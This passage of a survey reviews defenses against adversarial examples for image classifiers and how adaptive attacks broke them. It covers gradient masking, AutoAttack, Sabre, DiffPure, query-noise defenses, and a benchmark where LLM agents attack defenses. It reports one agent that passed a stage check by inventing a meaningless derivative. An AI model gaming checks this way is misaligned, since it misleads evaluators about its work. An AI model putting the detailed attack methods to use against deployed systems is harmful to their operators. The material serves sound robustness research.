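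Their results with averaged gradients are more informative than the slope test. At a budget of 4/255, the vision transformer's accuracy was 57.62% when the attack averaged five draws per step, 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. The main results used five, so a good part of the robustness they report came from errors in the attacker's gradient. An attacker could remove the sampling error by running all four filters at every step.

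### Adaptive attacks on thirteen defenses

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defenses had faced one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences to see whether this had made robustness claims more reliable. They found that it had not, because their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what the designers had reported.

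Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses they studied. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks simpler than the designers' and added complexity only when plain gradient descent failed. One defense applied the function $\log(\exp(y))$ near the output. This function is mathematically equal to $y$, but computing it numerically made the gradients unstable, and removing the function broke the defense.

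Another defense combined three networks, four scores and random sampling, and showed two of the warning signs. Its designers' attacks did not reduce its accuracy to 0% on handwritten digits even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random changes, and a few thousand trials per image reduced accuracy to below 50%. This worked mainly because the model's scores varied so much from run to run that repeated attempts eventually produced a wrong answer.

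Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. They also acknowledge that proper testing might show that some of the ideas add robustness. The designers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen masks its gradients on purpose. An ordinary network passes each unit's output through a continuous function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in a layer:

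$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's size, 10% in the version with the best reported results.

Suppose a layer has three units with outputs 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49, and it keeps the two largest and sets the third to zero. The next layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and −2, which gives a score of $0.90+2(0.50)=1.90$. The gradient with respect to the third unit's original output is zero. But if a tiny change to the image raises that output to 0.51, the third unit replaces the second and the score drops to $0.90-2(0.51)=-0.12$. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the score from 0.92 to 0.88.

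A deep network has thousands of such units, and every switch changes the inputs to the next layer, where it can cause more switches. This breaks the loss into small pieces with jumps between them. The gradient is correct within each piece but doesn't reflect the jumps.

The designers tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. They called this transfer attack the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks of the same design can differ a lot internally, and examples then need larger changes to transfer between them. They considered the most serious gap to be the lack of score-based and label-only attacks, which can outperform gradient attacks when the gradient is masked.

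They first ran PGD for 400 steps on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The loss rose and fell without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the model's lead for the correct class changed along a random direction. This lead stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels, even though the input changed by no more than 0.1%.

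Their final attack therefore estimates the slope over a much wider region. At each step it draws 20,000 random points around the current image, with a spread equal to the whole budget. Tramèr and colleagues present this as a black-box attack based on finite differences, but the formula they print averages ordinary gradients at the noisy points:

$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j),y)+\nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\Big]$$

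Here $M$ is 20,000, $\sigma$ is 8/255 and each $\delta_j$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference matters for this defense because averaging gradients captures the slope of each piece but leaves out the jumps, while differences in the loss, as in NES, include both. The factor $1/\sigma$ also belongs to a finite difference, so the formula probably contains an error.

The attack ran for 100 steps and used two million random points per image. It reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained network, and from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-Winners-Take-All keeps about 47% accuracy at this budget, so adding the activation function had destroyed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used during training was probably too weak to make the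 network much more robust.

### When the objective is wrong

An attack can fail even with a perfect gradient if it maximizes the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues found this in a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise $\delta$ to an input and checks how the logits $z$ respond. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$, it computes

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big] + \big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]$$

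and rejects the input if the total is above a threshold. The first term is large if noise often changes the prediction, and the second if the model is unusually confident in it.

Standard attacks produce examples that are either too confident or too sensitive to noise. PGD keeps raising the loss, so its examples have very high confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change and ends close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. The designers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the prediction stable but leaves the confidence too high.

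Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an adversarial example with the same logits by minimizing $\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$. The designers had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255, but it caught 17% of the new ones. When the attack also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images.

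*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places the thirteen defenses in a longer series that began with ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded. According to the paper, adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images, and its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

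### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defense is slow, and designers have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, offered a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy,
- APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR),
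- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and
- Square Attack, which uses only output scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different methods. On some classifiers, one attack fails completely while another works well. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different images, so two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy may together leave much less.

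The DLR loss avoids the problem that large logits cause for cross-entropy. With $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three largest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the ratio has a minus sign in front, so the loss is positive when the model is wrong. If the logits are 10, 4 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-(10-4)/(10-2)=-0.75$. Multiplying the logits by 100, as distillation at $T=100$ roughly does, gives $-600/800$, so the loss is unchanged. With these larger logits, cross-entropy would have a gradient of zero because the wrong classes' probabilities are too small to store.

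AutoAttack made defenses easier to compare. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. The paper also replaces the manual choice of attacks with an automatic search for good combinations.

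The DLR loss needs at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-largest logit. The ballot classifiers have only two, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator, leaving the logit difference in the table above. This removed the protection against rescaling, but they found that the attack still worked.

A more general limitation is that AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defense. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, so if a defense masks them, the evaluator has to supply a usable substitute. Guesmi and Shafique tested a vision transformer with JPEG compression in front of it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.10% when the attack did not account for the compression, and 0% when they added BPDA and averaged gradients. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to testing detectors, because it tries only to change the predicted class, not to avoid detection. Croce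 and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

### Sabre

Sabre, a defense published in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference, cleans an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers claimed that it was three times as robust as the best existing defense and cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% for perturbations of up to 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code.

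The published results contained several warning signs. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. A hundred steps of PGD reduced accuracy less than one step of FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist of good practice and screenshots from the paper, it pointed out the high accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the rise in accuracy under attack.

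The designers answered each criticism with new code, and every version interfered with the gradient in a different way.

| Version of the code | What spoiled the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA around a step that was already differentiable | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A rounding function that slopes the wrong way | Add BPDA | Attack succeeds on 21% of MNIST and 100% of CIFAR-10 |
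| Third | Rounding to eight levels | Skip the rounding during the search | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | A gradient that points the wrong way, cause unknown | Reverse every step | 4% accuracy |

The first error, the opposite of the usual one, was using BPDA on a cleaning step that already had a correct derivative. BPDA replaced that derivative with the identity function's, which was less useful to the attack. The designers explained that they had used BPDA to guarantee a derivative regardless of implementation details.

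The second version rounded the input with a function that was meant to be differentiable. For a scaled value $x$ and a small constant $e$, the code subtracts $(1+e)x-\lfloor x\rfloor$ from $x$ and then adds 1 if the value should round up. Leaving aside that last part, the result is

$$x-\big[(1+e)x-\lfloor x\rfloor\big]=\lfloor x\rfloor-ex$$

True rounding is flat between its jumps, but this function falls with a slope of $-e$. The slope can be arbitrarily small because PGD uses only its sign, and a negative sign moves every pixel in the direction that weakens the attack. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

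The 21% on MNIST is the exception among these results because this version turned every pixel black or white, which alone protects handwritten digits well. An earlier defense that did nothing else had limited attacks to 13%, so the rest of Sabre slightly weakened the protection. When Carlini rounded pixel values to tenths instead, the attack succeeded on every digit. The 100% on CIFAR-10 came from a model he had trained himself, because the designers had not yet released theirs.

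In the third version, rounding made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini left the rounding out of both the forward and backward passes while searching for adversarial examples, then put it back to test them. This worked because the eight levels were close enough to the original values, although the same method had been many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

The fourth break is less certain than the others. Carlini did not find out why the gradient pointed the wrong way, and the designers did not check the adversarial examples he sent them. It is also unclear which version of the code produced the published results. The designers had called rounding a necessary part of the defense, then removed it and said that the new code matched the original experiments. But the new code had 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, while the paper had reported 93%.

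Sabre's designers replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input. They had used AutoAttack for this and left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They accepted that adversarial examples should exist at a budget of 0.5 but argued that no attack was guaranteed to find them, which amounts to claiming that the examples are hard to find. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them.

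### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the attack has to be adjusted to each defense. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models could make those adjustments. The model works as an agent that can read files, write and run code, and try again. It receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of the images within a set budget.

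The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses, which the researchers found by filtering more than 600,000 papers. Most of the candidates did not run even after hours of work. Another 24 defenses come from an online course, whose authors had rewritten them to be easy to read. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages, following the steps a human expert would take. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got furthest on the 51 published defenses.

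| Stage | Defenses that passed | Usual reason for stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 | The code processed images in a way that was hard to convert |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 | A component had no obvious differentiable version |
| Attack with one step of FGSM | 13 | The gradient was not zero but was useless |
| Attack with many steps of PGD | 11 | The gradient did not lead to adversarial examples |

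The agent failed on more defenses because of software problems than because of masked gradients. Twenty defenses never ran in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of TensorFlow. Among the 31 that ran, masking was the main obstacle. In one case, a model gave a non-differentiable step a made-up derivative, the sum of the input pixels. This satisfies the second stage because the code now returns a gradient, but that gradient is unrelated to the loss. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never managed to repair them. Including a published attack on the same defense in the model's instructions did not help much.

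Newer models did better in the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published at the ICML conference. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, and all the agents combined broke 37%. On the rewritten course defenses, the two models had similar scores, 79% and 75%, and the agents combined broke 87%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the research code, and the attacks themselves are mostly standard, as Tramèr and colleagues had also found.

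The researchers caution that a success on the benchmark does not definitively break a defense, since they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of it. A failure is just as hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group adversarially trained has 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under PGD. The second figure is slightly more than half the first, so an agent that attacked the network as well as its designers did would be scored as failing.

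## 2022–2026: purifying the input with generative models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the purification defenses broken in 2018, used generative models that were soon out of date. By 2022 diffusion models produced better images than GANs did, and Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses one to clean images before classification. They claimed higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, without retraining the classifier. DiffPure became the standard target for re-evaluations, and their results differ widely because researchers computed the gradient and counted successful attacks differently.

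### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure first adds noise to the input $x$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

Here $z$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stop a tenth of the way to pure noise, where the two factors are about 0.95 and 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 0.063, about a fifth of the typical noise.

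The network then removes the noise a little at a time. In the version with discrete steps, each step computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z_t$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, and $\sigma_t z_t$ is a small amount of fresh noise. Purifying the same image twice therefore gives two slightly different results.

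Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. Too much noise also erases the image's content, so the defender has to choose a moderate amount. The proof covers adding noise, but not how the denoising network responds to any remaining trace of the perturbation.

DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 20 draws. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24%. DiffPure also remained robust when the type of attack changed, while adversarially trained networks do badly in that case.

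Much of that figure depended on randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise deterministically, accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but the result would be the same if randomness had mainly spoiled the attacker's gradient.

### Memory and the adjoint method

Every operation in DiffPure is differentiable, so in principle an attacker does not need BPDA. But backpropagation uses the network's internal values from every denoising step, and with dozens of steps these no longer fit in a graphics card's memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

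Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It solves a second equation that runs from the purified image back to the noisy one and rebuilds the intermediate images, so the computer does not have to store them. The gradient would be exact with infinitely small steps, but with real steps the rebuilt images drift away from the originals, and the attacker computes the network's derivatives at images the defense never produced. Suppose each forward step shrinks a value by 10%. A simple solver running backward adds 10% of the current value, which gives $0.9\times1.1=0.99$ of the original. After 100 steps it has recovered only 37% of the starting value.

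### Nine defenses that compute at test time

A few months before DiffPure appeared, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) had already given reason to distrust results of this kind. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, they re-tested nine defenses that run an iterative computation on each input, either to purify it or to adjust the network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except in the second row, where it is 2/255.

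| What the defense does to each input | Claimed | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Changes it to raise the loss for all classes together | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Changes it to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
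| Changes it until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Changes it until a detector considers it clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Changes it to restore structure typical of natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

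Four of the defenses made an already robust classifier worse. The one that raises confidence in the predicted class works purely by masking. It pushes each input further into the class the model has already chosen, so it can't change the predicted label except through numerical errors. But it makes the model so confident everywhere that gradient-based and score-based attacks no longer get a useful signal. A label-only attack with 10,000 queries left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defense.

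Two other claims depended on AutoAttack's default behavior of returning the original image when an attack fails. The designers had attacked the classifier alone and transferred the results to the defended one, so most of their "adversarial examples" were clean images. In the differential-equation case, Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest unsuccessful attempts instead, and accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

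The last defense in the table is a close relative of DiffPure. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the purifier, although the purifier was differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the purifier's real gradient, averaged over 200 draws per step, and accuracy fell to half of what had been claimed. It was still the only one of the nine defenses to give an otherwise undefended classifier substantial accuracy under attack.

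### A shortened chain

Lee and Kim found a way to approximate DiffPure's gradient with less computation. Because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, they backpropagated through a shortened chain that fits in memory, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Under PGD with 20 draws per step, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint gradient.

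BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, left the diffusion purifier with 81.45% accuracy. The identity function approximates rounding well, but a diffusion purifier suppresses most small changes and lets a few through, and the identity function does not distinguish between them.

The choice of gradient can reverse a comparison between defenses. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses guidance, which steers the image toward the original input during noise removal to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two similarity measures for guidance.

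| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under the shortened-chain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, guidance seems harmless. With the better gradient it is plainly damaging, since the input it steers toward contains the attacker's perturbation.

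Lee and Kim also proposed a defense that purifies the input in eight rounds and averages over ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.82% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it did slightly better than adversarial training, with 42.15% against 39.11%. Lee and Kim did not design a new attack for it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) later cut its accuracy to around 20% at 8/255 in a small test. Evaluation is slow, since by their timing purifying 100 images takes over an hour, or over 36 seconds each. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 purifications, or over 40 hours for a single image.

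### Exact gradients

An attacker can use checkpointing to save memory, though it takes more time. The forward pass stores only the image between steps, which is small, and the backward pass reruns each step to recover the network's internal values. This gives the exact gradient if the code is correct. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagated through the chain in segments, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing and found that both DiffPure and GDMP did worse than claimed. *ADBM* (2024) still described the existing attacks on DiffPure as insufficient.

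Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier gradient code for diffusion purifiers that they examined. Some code rounded the time of each step differently in the forward and backward passes, so the network ran at slightly different noise levels. Much of it purified copies of the input one at a time and so averaged too few random draws. For guided purifiers, the gradient left out the input's effect on the guidance. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so including this effect requires second derivatives, which the usual software does not compute by default.

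This last fault almost completely hid the weakness of a later defense, MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without the guidance path, the attacker has no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's designers had reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues restored the path and averaged 128 draws, accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

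For DiffPure the correction was smaller. With one purified copy per image, their attack left 48.05% accuracy, compared with 62.11% for an earlier exact-gradient attack. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, wrote their own checkpointed attack and measured 45.69%. Both results are close to Lee and Kim's result from the shortened chain, so the remaining accuracy probably does not come from errors in any one group's gradient.

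### One draw or many

Kassis and colleagues also report much lower figures for DiffPure, such as 17.19%, under a stricter rule for counting success. The table lists results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Source | Gradient | Draws averaged per attack step | The defense holds if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 20 | one copy is classified correctly | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened chain | 20 | one copy is | 46.84% |
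| Du and colleagues | Exact | 20 | one copy is | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 20 | the average of 50 copies is | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | all of 20 copies are | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | the majority of 10 copies is | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | all of 10 copies are, at every attack step | 17.19% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier, which by Lee and Kim's measurements is slightly more robust.

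If the model misclassifies an attacked image with probability $p$ after each purification, it classifies all ten purified copies correctly with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. A majority vote over the ten fails only if at least six are misclassified.

| $p$ | One copy correct | All ten correct | Majority not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

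An image with $p=20\%$ will very likely pass under a vote, but very likely fail if a single failure counts. The rule behind the 17.19% is stricter because it checks ten copies at each of up to 100 attack steps. Even if an image failed only once in 100 purifications, a thousand checks would almost certainly find a failure. Athalye and colleagues used the opposite extreme for random resizing, counting an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten.

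Which rule is right depends on how the model is used. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer can resubmit a message until one copy gets through. Du and colleagues object that stopping at the first random draw on which the defense fails overstates the attack's strength, and prefer to treat the defended model as the average over its random choices. A defender can put that averaging into practice by purifying many copies of each input and combining the results, but this takes many times the computation.

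Averaging also reveals how strong an attack is. When Du and colleagues increased the number of copies from one to 50, accuracy fell from 45.69% to 42.75% under their own attack but rose from 55.49% to 61.57% under *DiffAttack*. As the table of probabilities suggests, averaging tends to correct images that are misclassified less than half the time and to make errors more likely on the rest. Du and colleagues' attack, the stronger of the two, had pushed more images past that halfway point.

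Using exact gradients and many copies, two groups measured about 40% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier falls to zero. Some of this is probably robustness, but the figures are still upper bounds, and adversarial training does better. Kassis and colleagues argue that the defense fails in principle because an attacker can steer the denoising network as well as the classifier. Their argument explains how attacks succeed but does not establish how many images they succeed on within a given budget. Another of their attacks spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels and leaves DiffPure with only 2.73% accuracy, even with voting. But it limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, and it also reduced an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78%.

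### Compression and realistic reconstructions

The best evidence that a purifier can do more than mask gradients comes from image compression. Räber and colleagues put learned compressors, which are pairs of networks that reduce an image to a short code and then rebuild the image, in front of ImageNet classifiers. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, while others are also trained to produce realistic images by inventing plausible texture where the code has lost detail. The compressors are deterministic and fast, so evaluating them avoids the two main difficulties of evaluating diffusion purifiers.

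The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 under ten steps of PGD. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable level of realism.

| Compressor | No attack | Gradient of the classifier alone | True gradient | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
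| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

The Hyperprior compressor only masked its gradient. Attacks using the true gradient failed, as did attacks that replaced it with random numbers, but an attack through a second network trained to imitate the compressor succeeded almost every time.

Against CRDR, by contrast, the true gradient gives the strongest of these attacks, as expected when a gradient is informative. Within the same network, more realism increased robustness without making the loss surface rougher. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 reduced accuracy to 1.30%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself makes the defense hard to attack.

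Longer attacks weaken the claim but don't refute it. At 4/255, the high-realism version kept 36.10% accuracy after ten steps of PGD, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400, so its accuracy had nearly levelled off. The low-realism version kept 7.68% after 400 steps. Part of the difference comes from the high-realism version's higher accuracy on clean images, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 31% against 17%. Its 19.22% is well below the 33.20% that Räber and colleagues quote for an adversarially trained network, though under a different attack. Adding CRDR to eleven of the most robust public classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one.

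The loss surface varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, at both levels of realism, and Räber and colleagues accept that both versions may mask gradients to some degree. CRDR's failure at a large perturbation budget does not rule out masking at a small one, because even a poor gradient can be enough to find adversarial examples when they are plentiful.

Räber and colleagues plotted the surface with a method from Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), who re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere*. That 2024 defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan is modeled on the human eye and combines several scales of an image. Räber and colleagues cite the re-evaluation among the cases where defenses failed once attackers approximated or smoothed the gradient. They tried approximations on CRDR but report no smoothing.

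The natural next tests would therefore be an attack that averages gradients over a wide region, like the one on k-Winners-Take-All, attacks from many random starts, and a long run of Square Attack or a label-only attack on the whole system. If any of these found adversarial examples for many of the images that survive 400 steps, the gradient was masked. If all of them stopped near 19%, robustness would be the better explanation, as it is for adversarially trained networks. Only a proof would settle the question, and proofs for diffusion purifiers exist for small 2-norm changes, but Kassis and colleagues note that they take thousands of random draws per image.

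### Purifiers in 2026

Evaluation practice still varies. *NADD* (2026), a diffusion purifier, uses PGD with 20 draws, as Lee and Kim recommend. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead uses BPDA with averaged gradients, because differentiating the full process takes too much computation. On images, that shortcut made DiffPure look far more robust than it was.

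Researchers have also extended purifiers from small images to agents that read web pages. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that picks one of five products on a shop page. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and could change every pixel of one product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible. With a diffusion purifier, the agent kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages. With simple transformations such as JPEG, tuned to harm clean pages no more than the purifier did, it kept at most 40.0%.

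An attacker can lower such figures without knowing the defense. In a separate test with questions about photographs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 70.6% against attacks prepared for qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added one attack prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 58.5%. To simulate attackers who know the purifier, they optimize through the whole defense, extend the attack from 60 to 180 steps to see whether it has converged, and check that accuracy does not rise with the budget.

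## 2020–2026: defenses against repeated queries

Researchers tested most purifiers against attackers who had the classifier's weights. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can keep the weights private, which leaves attackers to submit images and learn from the answers. The company can make those answers less useful by adding noise or altering the scores to mislead the attacker's search, and it can watch for customers who submit many similar images. These measures aim to make adversarial examples impractical to find, but they hardly change which images the model gets wrong.

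### The dispute over cost

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, argue that a deployed service needs different protection from what researchers usually measure. A service can't simply withhold confidence scores, because customers need them, and attacks that use these scores succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks take thousands. Attackers outside the company don't know the model or its defense, so they would have to use queries to discover the defense and then work out by hand how to get around it. On this view, a defense is worth having if it makes an attack cost more than it brings in.

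Athalye and colleagues argued that slowing an attack does not make a model more robust. They assume an attacker who has the weights and knows the defense, and ask whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, regardless of how many queries it takes to find them. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only scores, and ask how many images that attacker can fool with a fixed number of queries. A defense can therefore fail completely by the first standard and still be useful by the second.

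A claim about what an attack costs holds only for a particular attacker, price and date. Between 2017 and 2020, better attacks made undefended ImageNet classifiers far cheaper to fool. The value of an attack also varies. For example, a spammer who finds one image that passes a filter can send it a million times.

### Noise and averaging

Suppose a service adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every logit. An attacker who wants to know whether a change helped compares the correct class's lead over the runner-up on two images, which involves four noisy numbers. Submitting each image $k$ times and averaging leaves an error in the comparison with standard deviation

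$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{k}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

To judge a true difference $d$ correctly about 98% of the time, the attacker needs this error to be no more than half of $d$, which gives

$$k = \frac{16\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The table uses $\sigma=1$, the level that Javeri and colleagues chose when they tested output noise.

| True difference in the lead | Chance of judging it correctly from one query per image | Repeats per image for 98% |
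|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 4 |
| 1 | 69% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,600 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of repeated queries needed to average it out. Noise therefore hurts attacks that compare nearly identical images, as gradient estimators do, more than attacks that make large changes to the image. In tests by Javeri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, output noise cut the bandit attack's success rate from 98.03% to 47.70%, but Square Attack's only from 99.38% to 64.09%. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries and change the image by at most 0.05 in the infinity norm, and neither averaged the answers to repeated queries.

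Square Attack needed 73 queries on average against an undefended ResNet-50. Sending each query 64 times would raise that to about 4,700, which exceeds the query limits in most tests of these defenses, so the defense would look successful. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Clarifai once charged, an adversarial example would cost about 11 dollars instead of 18 cents.

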